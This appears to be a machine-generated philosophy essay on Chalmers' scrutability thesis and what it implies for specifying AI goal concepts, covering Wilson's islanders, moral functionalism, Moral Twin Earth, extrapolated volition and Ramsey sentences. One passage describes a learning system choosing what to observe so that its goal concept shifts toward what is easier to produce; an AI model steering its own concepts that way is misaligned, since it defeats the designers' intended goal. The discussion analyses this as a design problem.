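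The reply depends heavily on T, the "that's all" truth. Block and Stalnaker imagined a non-physical "ghost water" that exists alongside H₂O. PQTI has to exclude it, and deRosset's case of caloric fluid suggests that T may not exclude every rival of this kind. Polger, in *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction*, argues that the reply fails. In his review of Chalmers' book, he adds that scientists explaining a mechanism try to describe its causes completely, not to make the result derivable a priori. That is a good reason to think science can do without scrutability, but it does not show that an ideal reasoner could not carry out the derivation.

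If Block and Stalnaker are right, an AI system will need a standard of simplicity, as well as a description of the world and the concept of diamond, to work out what it should make. Two systems with the same description but different standards might disagree, because one identifies diamond with the carbon lattice and the other treats diamond as something further that always accompanies the lattice. Designers could give both systems the same standard, but they would be adding part of the goal's meaning themselves.

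### Islanders and aeroplanes

The credence test and the reply to Block and Stalnaker both assume that an ideal reasoner with a full description of a case can reach only one verdict. In 1982 the philosopher Mark Wilson told a story that casts doubt on this. The people of an isolated island use the word "bird" for the flying creatures around them and have never seen an aeroplane. When one flies overhead, they call it a great silver bird. They keep calling aeroplanes birds even after they find some on the ground and see people climb out.

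In a second version of the story, the islanders first find an aeroplane lying in the forest and take it for a strange kind of house. When they later see one in the air, they say that some houses can fly, and it does not occur to them to call it a bird. In both versions, the islanders end up knowing the same facts about aeroplanes and believe that they have used "bird" in the same way all along. Nothing in their earlier use of the word shows that either group is mistaken.

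Chalmers can describe the case in several ways. Suppose someone had given the islanders a full account of aeroplanes, in flight and on the ground, before they saw any. If on ideal reflection they would have called aeroplanes birds, aeroplanes were in the primary intension of "bird" from the start, and the islanders in the second story have changed the concept or made a mistake. If they would have reached no verdict, it was indeterminate whether "bird" applied to aeroplanes, and each group has made the concept more precise in its own way.

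A third possibility is that their dispositions already depended on order. Suppose their credence in "aeroplanes are birds" was 0.95 given that they first saw one in flight, and 0.05 given that they first found one on the ground. Each group would then end up with the credence it already had conditional on what it later saw, so the credence test would show no change of concept in either story. The primary intension of "bird" would include aeroplanes in scenarios where the people at the centre first saw them flying. This is formally possible, because a scenario includes the history of its speakers, but it is odd. It makes sense that the reference of "water" depends on which liquid its speakers encountered, but few people would accept that whether an aeroplane is a bird depends on whether someone first saw it in the air or on the ground.

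The second description, that the old concept left the matter open, seems the most natural. Friedrich Waismann had noticed such gaps before Wilson and called this feature of ordinary concepts open texture. Matteo De Benedetto discusses Waismann's work and Wilson's together as "indeterminate models of conceptual change". Chalmers' framework allows indeterminate verdicts, so Wilson's story does not refute it. But the islanders did not feel they were deciding anything. If gaps of this kind are common and speakers fill them without noticing, then a primary intension will settle much less than the tidy examples suggest.

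### Schroeter against fixed rules

Laura Schroeter goes further, denying Chalmers's claim that a person who judges a fully specified scenario differently at two times has either failed to reason ideally or changed the meaning of a word. In her view, competent speakers rely on examples, rough descriptions, theories and a sense of what other speakers are doing. They may come to reject any of these, and they have no fixed rule that tells them what a word applies to in every scenario. When they meet a new case, they try to make the best sense of the whole practice, and their conclusion depends on what they believed at the start. Two people who reason perfectly, or one person at two times, can therefore reach different verdicts and still be talking about the same thing. The concept is the same because they belong to one continuing practice, in which each speaker tries to keep to the topic.

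A New York trial in 1818 illustrates Schroeter's view. State law required inspectors to examine fish oil, and a merchant refused to pay for the inspection of whale oil, arguing that whales are not fish. A naturalist testified that whales breathe air and suckle their young, but the jury still found that whale oil was fish oil. On Chalmers' view, if no relevant fact was missing and everyone reasoned well, the naturalist and the jury had different concepts of fish and were partly talking past each other. On Schroeter's view, they could have shared a concept and disagreed about how best to continue using it.

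Chalmers could say that neither side reasoned ideally, and that with enough time and information they would have agreed. That may be true of whales, but he needs this prediction about ideal reasoning to hold for every concept and every starting point. He also lacks an account of which inferences a speaker must accept to have a concept at all. Timothy Williamson argued that someone could fully understand "vixen" without being disposed to infer that a vixen is a female fox. Donaldson reports that Chalmers accepts this criticism of an earlier proposal but, as far as Donaldson can tell, offers no replacement for the proposal.

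Brigandt (2013), in *A Critique of David Chalmers' and Frank Jackson's Account of Concepts*, argues that the account is inadequate for concepts of natural kinds in biology. Jackson claims that conceptual analysis helps to explain how people sort things into categories and how meanings change, and that even its opponents rely on it in practice. Laurence and Margolis (2003), in *Concepts and Conceptual Analysis*, reject all of this. Chalmers does not need all of Jackson's claims, because scrutability concerns what an ideal reasoner could work out rather than how people actually sort things. But his view requires that facts about a speaker settle what ideal reasoning should conclude from her concept, and Schroeter argues that these facts may leave more than one conclusion open.

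### Order and training

Wilson and Schroeter wrote about human speakers, but their arguments suggest a problem for a concept that an AI system learns in training. A simple program shows how the order in which it meets new things can matter. Suppose it sorts things by a score, from 0 for a typical bird to 10 for a typical house. It starts with one example of each and adds every new thing to the category with the nearer average score. An aeroplane scores 4.5 in flight and 5.5 on the ground.

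If the program receives the flying aeroplane first, it classifies it as a bird, since 4.5 is closer to 0 than to 10. The average for birds rises to (0 + 4.5) / 2 = 2.25. The aeroplane on the ground is then 3.25 away from the average for birds and 4.5 away from the average for houses, so the program classifies it as a bird too. If the program receives the aeroplane on the ground first, it classifies it as a house, and the average for houses falls to (10 + 5.5) / 2 = 7.75. The flying aeroplane is then 3.25 away from the average for houses and 4.5 away from the average for birds, so the program classifies it as a house too. The program therefore classifies both aeroplanes as birds or both as houses, depending on the order in which it receives the same examples.

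Trained neural networks are far more complicated than this, and repeated training on the same examples may reduce the effect of their order. But if a system's goal concept did depend on order in this way, a complete description of the world outside the system would not determine what the concept applied to. One would also need to know the system's training history. That history is part of the physical facts, so an ideal reasoner with PQTI could still predict the system's verdict. But the verdict would not be what the designers wanted, because they never intended the order of the examples to convey anything about birds.

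They could look for such effects by training several copies on the same examples in different orders and comparing their verdicts on unfamiliar cases. Where the copies disagree, the examples have probably left the concept open, and a person should decide. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the examples settle the concept, because all the copies might share a bias from their design.

A system that keeps learning while it pursues its goal has a further problem, because it can influence what it sees next. Suppose its goal is to increase the number of birds, and it predicts that studying aeroplanes in flight would lead it to count them as birds. If building aeroplanes is easier than protecting nesting sites, the system has a reason to study aeroplanes first, much as the system in the diamond colony had a reason to change what children call diamonds. Fixing the reference of "bird" before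 the system plans removes this incentive only if the concept already determines whether aeroplanes count as birds. If it doesn't, someone other than the system has to decide before the system chooses what to observe.

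## Whether moral truths follow from a non-moral description

How people apply words such as "good", "harm" and "fair" matters much more than whether islanders count aeroplanes as birds, and people also disagree about it more. Suppose the council of a town in a drought tells an AI system to divide the remaining water fairly. The system has a complete description of the town in the terms of PQTI, and can work out from it how thirsty each person is, who needs water for a dialysis machine, what every farmer stands to lose and what the council promised the oldest families in 1950. One councillor wants equal shares, another wants most of the water to go to those who need it most, and a third wants to keep the promise. The councillors agree on all these facts. Could an ideal reasoner derive which division is fair?

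A truth is non-moral if someone could state it without using moral words. Some goal words, such as "harm", are only partly moral. A reasoner could find broken bones in P and pain in Q, so much of what people call harm is easy to derive. But two people who agree about every injury and every feeling may still disagree about whether an undiscovered lie harmed the man who believed it.

### Chalmers' argument

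Chalmers counts moral truths among the hard cases for PQTI. He goes through the main theories of morality without defending any of them, and argues that no plausible theory implies that there are moral truths an ideal reasoner could not derive.

Naturalists think that moral properties are natural properties, which people can study by observation. Some compare "good" to "water", which refers to the liquid in the seas. On Richard Boyd's view, roughly, "good" refers to whatever property in fact regulates people's use of the word, perhaps a cluster of things that satisfy human needs. An ideal reasoner could identify this property in the same way that she identifies the liquid, and then work out which things have it.

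Non-naturalists deny that goodness is a natural property, but many of them think people can know basic moral principles a priori. In 1930, W. D. Ross compared the principle that one ought to keep promises, other things being equal, to an axiom of mathematics. If he was right, the reasoner learns from the description that the council made a promise, and from reflection that promises create duties. She then knows a priori that if the description is true, the council has a duty to the old families. Ross did not think people could be equally certain how to rank such duties when they conflict, so this kind of knowledge might not be enough for the system to decide between the old families and the dialysis patient.

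Relativists think a moral claim is true or false only according to someone's standard, such as the speaker's. The reasoner can find that standard among the facts about the speaker's society and apply it. If anti-realists are right, there are no moral truths, so she cannot fail to derive any.

The most serious threat to moral scrutability is that ideal reasoners might agree on every non-moral truth and still disagree about morality. Chalmers writes that it is not obvious whether this could happen, in a draft reproduced in the blog post *Getting Moral Truths from Non-Moral Truths* (2010). If it could, he thinks the natural conclusion is that neither side is simply right, which leads to anti-realism or relativism. The remaining option is a hard-line realism, on which one side is right but no amount of knowledge and reflection would reveal which. He finds this unattractive because the best reason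 to believe in moral truths is that we seem to know some.

Brian Garrett, who reviewed the book in 2013, replies that a realist can accept that people know moral truths but insist that they know them only from other moral truths. For example, a woman might know that the council should keep a particular promise because she knows that promises bind, and know that from another moral truth. This reply needs an account of where the chain begins. If it begins with a principle she knows a priori, the ideal reasoner can use the same principle. If the chain is circular, each belief in it is supported only by beliefs that depend on it. Garrett's realist therefore needs a source of moral knowledge that an ideal reasoner with full information would lack.

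Chalmers' fallback is to add principles containing normative terms, such as "ought", to the base. But if these principles are not a priori, some scenarios will have the same non-moral description but different moral truths. Suppose the system is 60 per cent confident that need outweighs old promises and 40 per cent confident of the opposite. It could measure thirst and read archives indefinitely without changing its confidence in either view. Its designers would have to supply the principle, with no better evidence for it than the system has.

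The fallback shows how much Chalmers' purpose differs from the designers'. He needs to show only that no moral truth is underivable from the non-moral description, and this would also hold if there were no moral truths. But the absence of moral truths would not help a system that has to divide the water.

### Hunt's two objections

In *Unscrutable Morality*, Marcus Hunt (2020) argues that Chalmers changes the question when he reaches morality. Chalmers's thesis is that all truths follow from PQTI, but here he asks whether moral truths follow from *non-moral* truths, remarking that this more general question is easier. Hunt points out that non-moral truths include far more than PQTI, such as truths about law and money, about what people intend, and about which beliefs are reasonable. One example of a non-moral truth outside PQTI is "The council made a promise in 1950". P describes the ink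 on the document and Q describes what it was like to sign it, but the reasoner still has to derive that this was a promise.

Chalmers treats several of his other hard cases in the same way, and Hunt suspects that the derivations are circular, each relying on the success of the others. According to Hunt, moral truths remain obviously scrutable from PQTI only if anti-realism is correct, because there would then be no moral truths to derive.

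Chalmers could close this gap if the derivations come in a suitable order. If PQTI settles what people intended, their intentions and customs settle what they promised, and all of this settles what is fair, then PQTI settles what is fair. The reasoning is circular only if an earlier step depends on a later one, which may happen with beliefs and intentions. Donald Davidson argued that we can work out what a person believes only by interpreting her as largely reasonable. If so, the reasoner needs truths about what is reasonable before deriving anyone's intentions, and philosophers dispute those truths much as they dispute moral ones. Hunt is therefore right that Chalmers has not shown his claim to be true, but the objection gives no reason to think it is false.

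Hunt's longer objection is about moral sensibility theories, on which a person needs the right emotional responses to find out what is right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* describes two weaker views, that emotions explain why people have moral thoughts and that moral judgments consist partly of emotions. Chalmers answers that an ideal reasoner would then need "a big heart as well as a big brain", but Hunt doubts that any heart could be big enough.

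Suppose someone uses the Cosmoscope to relive a day in the life of Vlad the Impaler, the fifteenth-century prince. If she feels only what Vlad felt, she has his pleasure in cruelty but not the horror through which a good person would learn that it was wrong. If she keeps her own point of view, she is horrified by his feelings but does not have them, so she misses whatever someone learns by repenting of cruelty they once enjoyed.

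Emotions can also interfere with one another. A person can hold thousands of beliefs at once, but she cannot feel afraid and safe at the same time, and joy and amazement tend to merge into a single feeling. Hunt argues that having the emotions one after another would not solve the problem, because a powerful experience can change a person's character and so prevent other experiences, and remembering an emotion is not the same as having it. He adds, citing Seneca, that a gift calls for different feelings depending on whether the receiver is the giver's superior, inferior or equal, and nobody can be all three.

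These arguments make it doubtful that one person could know *every* moral truth. But scrutability requires only that an ideal reasoner could know each truth, not that she could know them all together. Chalmers could also use different ideal reasoners for different truths. Hunt accepts that Chalmers might not be troubled, since a community could collectively know all the moral truths, and he limits his conclusion to sensibility theories.

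If such a theory were correct, an AI system without emotions would have a more basic difficulty, because it could not discover by reasoning alone that Vlad's acts were wrong. It could use P and Q to predict how anyone would react to them. But Vlad and his victims reacted differently, and to decide whose reactions to trust, the system would already have to answer the moral question of which sensibility is right.

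### From "is" to "ought"

In 1740 David Hume complained that writers on morality begin with statements about what is and suddenly move to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how the second follow from the first. Later philosophers turned this complaint into the logical principle that no valid argument has only non-moral premises and a moral conclusion.

In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior published a counterexample to the principle that no moral conclusion follows logically from non-moral premises. From "tea-drinking is common in England" it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. If this "either–or" sentence is moral, Prior has derived a moral conclusion from a non-moral premise. If it is not, he can combine it with another non-moral premise, "tea-drinking is not common in England", to derive that all New Zealanders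 ought to be shot, which is certainly a moral conclusion.

Neither argument would help a system find a fair division of water. In the version that starts from the facts about tea, the moral words don't affect validity, since the argument would be just as valid if its second half were "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs". The other version needs a premise that contains "ought", which PQTI excludes. So a weaker form of Hume's claim still holds: no informative moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises by formal logic alone.

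Chalmers can accept this. Formal logic alone does not lead from "the cup is red all over" to "the cup is not green all over" either, yet people know a priori that if the first is true, so is the second. Scrutability depends on whether people, on ideal reflection, could know similar conditionals whose conclusions are "ought" claims.

G. E. Moore's open question argument (1903) seems to count against the view that moral truths follow from a non-moral description. A competent speaker can grant that an act fits any non-moral description, such as "increases happiness", and still sensibly ask whether the act is good. By contrast, nobody who understands the words can grant that a man is unmarried and sensibly ask whether he is a bachelor. Moore concluded that no non-moral description gives the meaning of "good".

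Moore's argument rules out, at most, obvious definitions. Whether 2,147,483,647 is prime is an open question for anyone who hasn't checked, although the answer is a priori. A moral question could likewise be open to us but not to an ideal reasoner. The argument also doesn't affect Boyd's naturalism, since people could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O until chemists found out. To refute moral scrutability, Moore's followers would have to show that a moral question stays open even after someone has considered a complete description of the world and every relevant argument. No one has been in that position, so intuitions about it are weak evidence for either side.

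### Supervenience and moral functionalism

In 1998 Frank Jackson argued that moral properties are nothing over and above non-moral ones. He started from the claim, which almost everyone accepts, that the moral supervenes on the non-moral. By Chalmers' definition of supervenience, this means that any two possible worlds with the same non-moral properties also have the same moral properties. For example, if two towns were alike in every non-moral respect, including how their councils divided the water, then either both councils acted rightly or neither did.

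Jackson then imagines a complete non-moral description of each possible right act and its surroundings, with all the descriptions joined by "or". Because of supervenience, any act that fits one of these descriptions must be right, so the combined description and the word "right" apply to exactly the same acts in every possible world. Jackson holds that two expressions that match in this way pick out the same property. He concludes that rightness is the property that the non-moral description picks out.

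Many philosophers reject the last step. In any possible world, every triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles, yet having equal sides seems to be a different property from having equal angles. Even if the argument succeeds, it would be of limited use to an AI system. Supervenience guarantees that cases with the same non-moral description get the same moral verdict, but the system can't work out from this what the verdict is. Similarly, a student who knows that her examiner follows a fixed marking scheme can be sure that two identical scripts will get the same mark, but she can't work out from this what the mark will be.

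Moral functionalism, the theory of what moral words mean that Jackson developed with Philip Pettit, is supposed to fill this gap. In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) begin with folk morality, the network of beliefs through which people learn and use moral words. Its input clauses lead from non-moral descriptions to moral ones, as in "inflicting suffering is bad". Its internal clauses connect moral terms with each other, as in "what is best is always permissible". Its output clauses connect moral beliefs with action, as in "people who think they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians".

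Let T(M₁, …, Mₙ) be one long sentence that states all of folk morality, with M₁ to Mₙ as its moral terms. Replacing each moral term with a variable gives the Ramsey sentence of the theory: there are properties x₁ to xₙ such that T(x₁, …, xₙ). This sentence contains no moral words. If "right" was the *i*th term, Jackson and Pettit can now define it:

*y* is right if and only if there are properties x₁, …, xₙ such that *y* has xᵢ and T(x₁, …, xₙ).

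On this definition, to be right is to have whatever property plays the "right" role in folk morality. An ideal reasoner would search PQTI for properties that stand in the relations folk morality describes, and could then say which acts have the property that plays the "right" role. A detective uses the same method when she works out that one person forged the letter, another posted it and the two were sisters, and then checks the town for people who fit.

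Jackson and Pettit's main evidence is how philosophers argue. Critics of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that brings about the most good, object that it sometimes permits punishing the innocent, that it demands too much, and that nobody could live by it. Each objection concerns an input, internal or output clause. Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians answered them all, there would be nothing left to argue about. Followers of Moore would disagree, because goodness might still be a further property that only moral words can pick out. Jackson and Pettit ask what reason there is to think that anything has such a property, and how two people could be sure that they had the same one in mind.

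The folk theory need not be correct in every detail, and people may come to reject some of its clauses. Jackson and Pettit define moral terms by "mature folk morality", the theory people would reach after removing its prejudices and contradictions. Whether anything is right depends on whether the Ramsey sentence of this theory is true, at least on a generous reading of its clauses. Jackson and Pettit compare this to the discovery that atoms could be split. People could have concluded that there were no atoms, but it was more sensible to stop requiring atoms to be indivisible. The programmers of 1910 needed their system to adjust in a similar way, but its type-6 token could not.

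All of this depends on people's moral views converging. Jackson and Pettit note that philosophers who publish on ethics presumably hope to convince their readers, but their hope is poor evidence that they would succeed. Jackson and Pettit concede that there may be several mature moralities, similar but not identical, and that some moral disputes would then be merely verbal. Need might outweigh an old promise in one mature morality but not in another. An ideal reasoner given a complete description of the drought would then derive one answer for each morality, and could not tell which answer the council had asked for.

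### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons described a case in which treating such disputes as verbal seems wrong. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" much as we do, to praise, to blame and to decide what to do. But a different property regulates their use of the word. Suppose ours is having good consequences, while theirs is keeping to certain duties. The properties differ because people on Moral Twin Earth feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less.

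If "right" worked like "water", visitors from Earth should conclude that "right" has a different meaning on Moral Twin Earth, as "water" does on Twin Earth. A visitor who says "it is right to break the promise" and a local who says "it is not right" would then both be correct. Horgan and Timmons find this incredible, because they think the two people plainly disagree about the same subject.

The case is awkward for Chalmers because, on two accounts of what "right" means, the communities are not disagreeing about the same thing. On the first account, both communities use "right" for whatever property regulates their own use of the word. The word then has the same primary intension on both planets but picks out different properties, so the speakers no more contradict each other than two people do when one says "I am hungry" and the other says "I am not". On the second account, as in moral functionalism,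 each community's own theory gives the word its meaning. The primary intensions are then different, and the speakers are talking past each other.

In his glossary, Chalmers calls a sentence translucent with respect to certain others if competent speakers who agree on all of those could have only a verbal dispute about it. If Horgan and Timmons are right, "it is right to break the promise" is not translucent with respect to the non-moral truths, because speakers can agree on all of those and still have a substantive dispute about it. One explanation is expressivism, according to which moral sentences express attitudes or plans rather than describe the world. On this view, the visitor and the local disagree as two passengers do when one wants to drive north and the other south.

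Philosophers dispute how much the case proves. Chalmers can reply that one of the communities would change its mind on ideal reflection. Janice Dowell argued in 2016 that competence in English gives nobody special insight into how to translate an imaginary language, so readers' confidence that the two communities disagree is weak evidence. Even if the communities do not disagree, that alone does not refute realism. Sharon Street used a similar case in 2006 to argue that no standard independent of both communities' attitudes makes one sense of "good" the right one. According to *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), Timothy Williamson was right to respond by asking why both communities could not be stating truths that do not depend on anyone's mind.

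The case shows designers a consequence of tying a system's goal to their own community's use of "right". If a neighbouring town objected to how the system shared a river, the system could accept everything the neighbours said and still carry on, on the grounds that they meant something else by "right".

### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's theory of what "right" means starts from an individual mind. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* introduces it with a woman who asks a friend to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. He finds only lemonade and brings her that, because he thinks she would want it if she knew what was there. Working out what she would want if she were better informed is called extrapolating her volition. Yudkowsky identifies what is right with the result of extrapolating a person's whole way of making decisions, as if she knew more, had considered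 more arguments and understood herself better.

The result is meant to be as objective as the number of apples on a table. A person can miscount the apples, and a pill that changed her count would not change how many there were. Similarly, a pill that made her want to kill people would not make killing right, because by "right" she means the result for the mind she actually has. Fixing the reference this way, as in the procedure suggested earlier for "diamond", removes the incentive to alter people's minds so that they approve of whatever is easiest to provide.

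Arbital lists Jackson's moral functionalism among the closest antecedents of Yudkowsky's theory, along with John Rawls and Nelson Goodman's reflective equilibrium and the ideal advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton. Jackson's and Yudkowsky's theories both explain rightness in non-moral terms and allow that people may need long reflection to find out what is right, which is also Yudkowsky's answer to Moore. But Jackson and Pettit start from a theory that a community shares, while Yudkowsky starts from one person at one moment.

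Arbital also classifies the theory as more synthetic than analytic, because people do not know their own starting state of mind a priori and so cannot find out what is right just by thinking about the word. This is compatible with scrutability because P and Q fully describe the person's mind, so "if PQTI is true, then this division is right" could be a priori even though "this division is right" is not.

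The theory needs a way to tell a good argument from something that merely changes a person's mind, such as a pattern of spirals that hijacks her brain. Yudkowsky separates the two using conditions that the person would endorse. But what she endorses may change as she learns more, and the arguments she hears early may affect how she judges later ones. As with the program that sorted birds and houses, presenting the same material in a different order could lead to a different result, and then her volition would have no single extrapolation.

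Moral Twin Earth is a problem here too. On Arbital's account, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would not disagree with us about what is right, since it would be acting on something else. By the same reasoning, two human communities whose extrapolated volitions differed would not disagree either. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) makes a related proposal for what an advanced AI should aim at, combining the volitions of many people. The proposal requires their volitions to overlap, even if they don't all mean the same thing by "right".

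### What a system with a moral goal could derive

Anti-realist theories are the easiest for Chalmers to accommodate but the least useful to designers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* explains that an expressivist can still call moral beliefs true in a deflationary sense, on which "it is true that lying is wrong" adds nothing to "lying is wrong". But the system would have to get the attitude that "lying is wrong" expresses from someone, since it could not derive that attitude from the facts.

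Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie think that moral claims are meant to describe the world but that none of them is true, so nothing is right or wrong. If they are right, a system told to minimize wrongdoing would find none in any possible future. Suppose the system is 95 per cent confident in the error theory and 5 per cent confident that breaking a promise is always wrong. It would then act entirely on the 5 per cent possibility, just as Yudkowsky's diamond agent acted entirely on the improbable possibility of a universe in which carbon is indivisible.

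The table compares what, on each view, a system could derive from a complete non-moral description. The entries combine the arguments above and go beyond what any one of these philosophers claims.

| View | What the system could derive | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moral functionalism | A verdict | If mature folk morality does not converge, each version has its own |
| Naturalism on which "good" works like "water" | A verdict | It holds only for the community whose use of the word fixes the reference |
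| Extrapolated volition | A verdict | It holds for one person, if extrapolating her volition has a single result |
| Non-naturalism with a priori principles | A verdict if the system reasons ideally; otherwise a verdict once principles are added | The principles may not rank conflicting duties |
| Relativism | A verdict once principles are added | The description includes everyone's principles, but someone has to choose whose to apply |
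| Hard-line realism | A verdict once principles are added | Nobody could know whether they were the correct ones |
| Sensibility theory | None, unless the system has the right emotional responses | Predicting people's reactions is not enough |
| Expressivism | None | Any principles added express the attitudes of the people who add them |
| Error theory | None | Every claim that an act is right or wrong is false |

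## Structural descriptions and changes in fundamental physics

Jackson and Pettit used a Ramsey sentence to remove the moral words from folk morality, and Chalmers applies the same technique to physics. A system that revises its physics may give up the physical terms in PQTI, so a base without such terms would be safer if all the other truths still followed from it.

Structural scrutability is the thesis that all truths follow from truths stated only in structural expressions. Chalmers counts logical expressions as structural, as well as expressions for laws, causes and what is fundamental. Roughly, something is fundamental if it does not exist in virtue of anything else.

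Taken literally, the thesis excludes Q, so anyone who thinks Mary learns something when she first sees red will want to keep terms for experience in the base. Chalmers's lecture slides keep these terms and shrink the physical part of the base in stages. He suggests that microphysical truths follow from truths about causes and observable qualities. He also suggests that truths about observable qualities follow from truths about experience, causes and space, and that truths about space may follow from truths about experience and causes alone.

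### Writing a theory without its own terms

Suppose a tiny world contains three beads, and its physics has two laws:

1. Any two charged beads repel each other.
2. A charged bead and a neutral bead attract each other.

Two of the beads are charged and the third is neutral. The first step is to replace "charged" and "neutral" with variables. The description becomes "There are properties X and Y such that, by law, any two things with X repel each other, and a thing with X and a thing with Y attract each other. Two things have X and a third has Y." To identify the charged beads, a reasoner can now look for the property whose bearers repel each other.

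"Repel" and "attract" still involve space, since two things repel each other if they cause the distance between them to grow. The second step replaces distance with a variable too. There are properties X and Y and a quantity D such that:

- by law, any two things with X cause D between them to grow;
- by law, a thing with X and a thing with Y cause D between them to shrink;
- two things have X and a third has Y.

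Apart from logic and simple comparisons of quantity, this Ramsey sentence uses only "law" and "cause". The same procedure would remove "mass", "spin" and "quark" from a real theory, although the resulting sentence would be enormous.

The sentence describes what X does but not what X is in itself, which philosophers call its quiddity. If charge had a different quiddity in another world but behaved the same way, the sentence would be true in both worlds. This hardly matters for a goal such as making diamonds, because people learned the word "diamond" from what the stones look like and do.

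### Newman's problem

One could also replace "law" and "cause" with variables. Bertrand Russell came close to this in 1927, when he argued that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Max Newman replied in 1928 that a description of pure structure conveys almost nothing.

To see why, let R replace "cause D to grow" and S replace "cause D to shrink". The bead theory then becomes the claim that there are properties X and Y and relations R and S such that two things have X, a third has Y, R holds between any two things with X, and S holds between anything with X and anything with Y. Consider a teaspoon, the Moon and yesterday's newspaper as the three things.

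| Variable | Among the beads | Among the other three things |
|---|---|---|
| X | beads 1 and 2 | the teaspoon and the Moon |
| Y | bead 3 | the newspaper |
| R | holds between beads 1 and 2 | holds between the teaspoon and the Moon |
| S | holds between bead 3 and each of the others | holds between the newspaper and each of the others |

The teaspoon and the Moon do not repel each other, but the sentence no longer requires them to. In logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation. Three things form nine ordered pairs, so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations among them, and some of these always have the required pattern. The sentence is therefore true of any three things, and we can learn from it only that the world contains at least three things. If designers defined "diamond" this way, a system could classify parts of any large enough heap of sand as diamonds.

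Keeping terms for experience in the sentence helps only a little. The world would then have to contain the right experiences, but the rest of it could still be any collection with the right number of things.

In a comment on Raatikainen's *Critical notice of Chalmers, Constructing the World (2012)*, from 2014, Chalmers mentions two ways to avoid this problem. One is to keep the terms for laws and causes, as in the earlier version of the bead sentence. The teaspoon and the Moon then fail the test, because no law makes them drive each other apart. The other is to allow "fundamental" as the only non-logical term and require the properties and relations to be fundamental, which excludes the property of being either a teaspoon or the Moon.

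Both repairs assume that real patterns differ objectively from arbitrary ones, and the reasoner has to grasp this difference without a definition. Chalmers accepts in his slides that the search for basic concepts may end in a circle, with "cause", "law" and "natural necessity" each explicable only through the others. Followers of Hume would object more strongly to the first repair. They think laws merely summarize what happens. If so, the base has to describe what happens in other terms before laws can summarize it.

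The first repair seems better for an AI's goal, though this inference goes beyond Chalmers' discussion. Suppose designers define "charged" by the bead theory and require X to be fundamental. If physicists then discover that a bead's charge comes from smaller parts, nothing meets the definition. Yudkowsky's type-6 token failed for the same reason. Designers can instead use "law" and "cause" in the role that defines a goal concept, and use "fundamental" only in the base from which the reasoner works out what fills that role.

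### Roles that outlast a theory

In the 1820s the French physicist Augustin-Jean Fresnel worked out how much light a glass surface reflects. He thought that light was a vibration in an elastic ether filling all of space. Physicists later gave up the ether and came to treat light as an electromagnetic wave, but they kept his equations. For light that strikes glass head-on from air, the reflected fraction is

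((*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1))²,

where *n* measures how strongly the glass bends light. With *n* = 1.5, this is (0.5 / 2.5)² = 0.04, or 4 per cent, on either theory.

Suppose a system built in Fresnel's time had the goal of making lenses that reflect as little light as possible. If its designers had defined light as a vibration of the ether, the goal would have turned out to refer to nothing when physicists abandoned the ether. If they had defined light as whatever travels from lamps to eyes, casts shadows and bends in glass, electromagnetic waves would have filled that role, much as atoms with parts fill the role that physicists in 1910 gave to indivisible atoms.

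The old theory's terms need not survive as long as something in the new theory plays the role they described. The match is rarely perfect. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, is only approximately true if Einstein's theory is correct, so strictly speaking nothing satisfies its Ramsey sentence. A usable definition therefore has to accept whatever fits closely enough, and someone has to decide how close a fit to require.

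### If space is not fundamental

Almost every practical goal involves space. A diamond is a lattice, which is an arrangement in space, and an instruction to store waste ten kilometres from a river is about distance. But physicists who work on quantum gravity take seriously the idea that their final theory may contain no space. In *Finding Space in a Nonspatial World*, Chalmers notes that space appears in everyday perception to be fundamental and Euclidean, with three absolute dimensions, but that according to science it is part of a four-dimensional, non-Euclidean spacetime that may not be fundamental.

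A spatial primitivist thinks that people have a basic concept of space, which they cannot explain in terms of what space does. If nothing in the world matches this concept, no stone has a shape and nothing is ten kilometres from anything else. To avoid this result, Chalmers recommends spatial functionalism, the view that "distance" refers to whatever plays a certain role, either in physics or in producing our experiences.

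A small example shows how a reasoner might recover distances from a base that does not mention them. Suppose the base gives only the strength of the interaction between each pair of objects: 100 for A and B, 25 for A and C, and about 11.1 for B and C. In everyday physics, the force of gravity between equal masses falls with the square of the distance. If the reasoner looks for distances that fit this pattern, and takes the distance from A to B as one unit, she gets:

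- A to B: √(100 / 100) = 1
- A to C: √(100 / 25) = 2
- B to C: √(100 / 11.1) ≈ 3

These fit on a straight line, with A between B and C. The reasoner can now judge that C is further from B than from A, although the base contains no word for "far". If the interaction between B and C had a strength of 1, however, their distance would have to be 10, which is impossible when B is one unit from A and C is two units from A. She would then have to conclude that nothing plays this role among the three objects. Because the base describes causal strengths, the claim that something plays the role can be false, unlike Newman's sentence about three things.

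The same thing usually plays both the physical role and the experiential role, but not always. In a badly programmed video game, the invisible barrier that stops a character may be a metre to the left of the wall on the screen, and a player who says "the wall" could mean either. Designers of a warehouse robot would presumably want "wall" to refer to whatever plays the physical role, since that is what the robot would crash into.

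Functionalism based on experience has a further difficulty. Daniel Stoljar argued that Chalmers' views on space conflict with his argument against materialism. That argument relies on our being able to conceive of zombies, which are physical duplicates of people that have no experiences. Roughly, if space is by definition whatever causes spatial experiences, then a world of zombies contains no space and so cannot be a physical duplicate of ours. In *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, Chalmers concedes an apparent tension but argues that he can hold both views.

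A similar puzzle arises for the waste store. If everyone moves away from the river, nobody is left to have spatial experiences, and the store might seem not to be at any distance from the water. The system can avoid this by fixing the reference of "distance" in advance, as suggested earlier for "diamond". The word would then refer to whatever causes spatial experiences in the system's designers now.

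### Tables in a simulation

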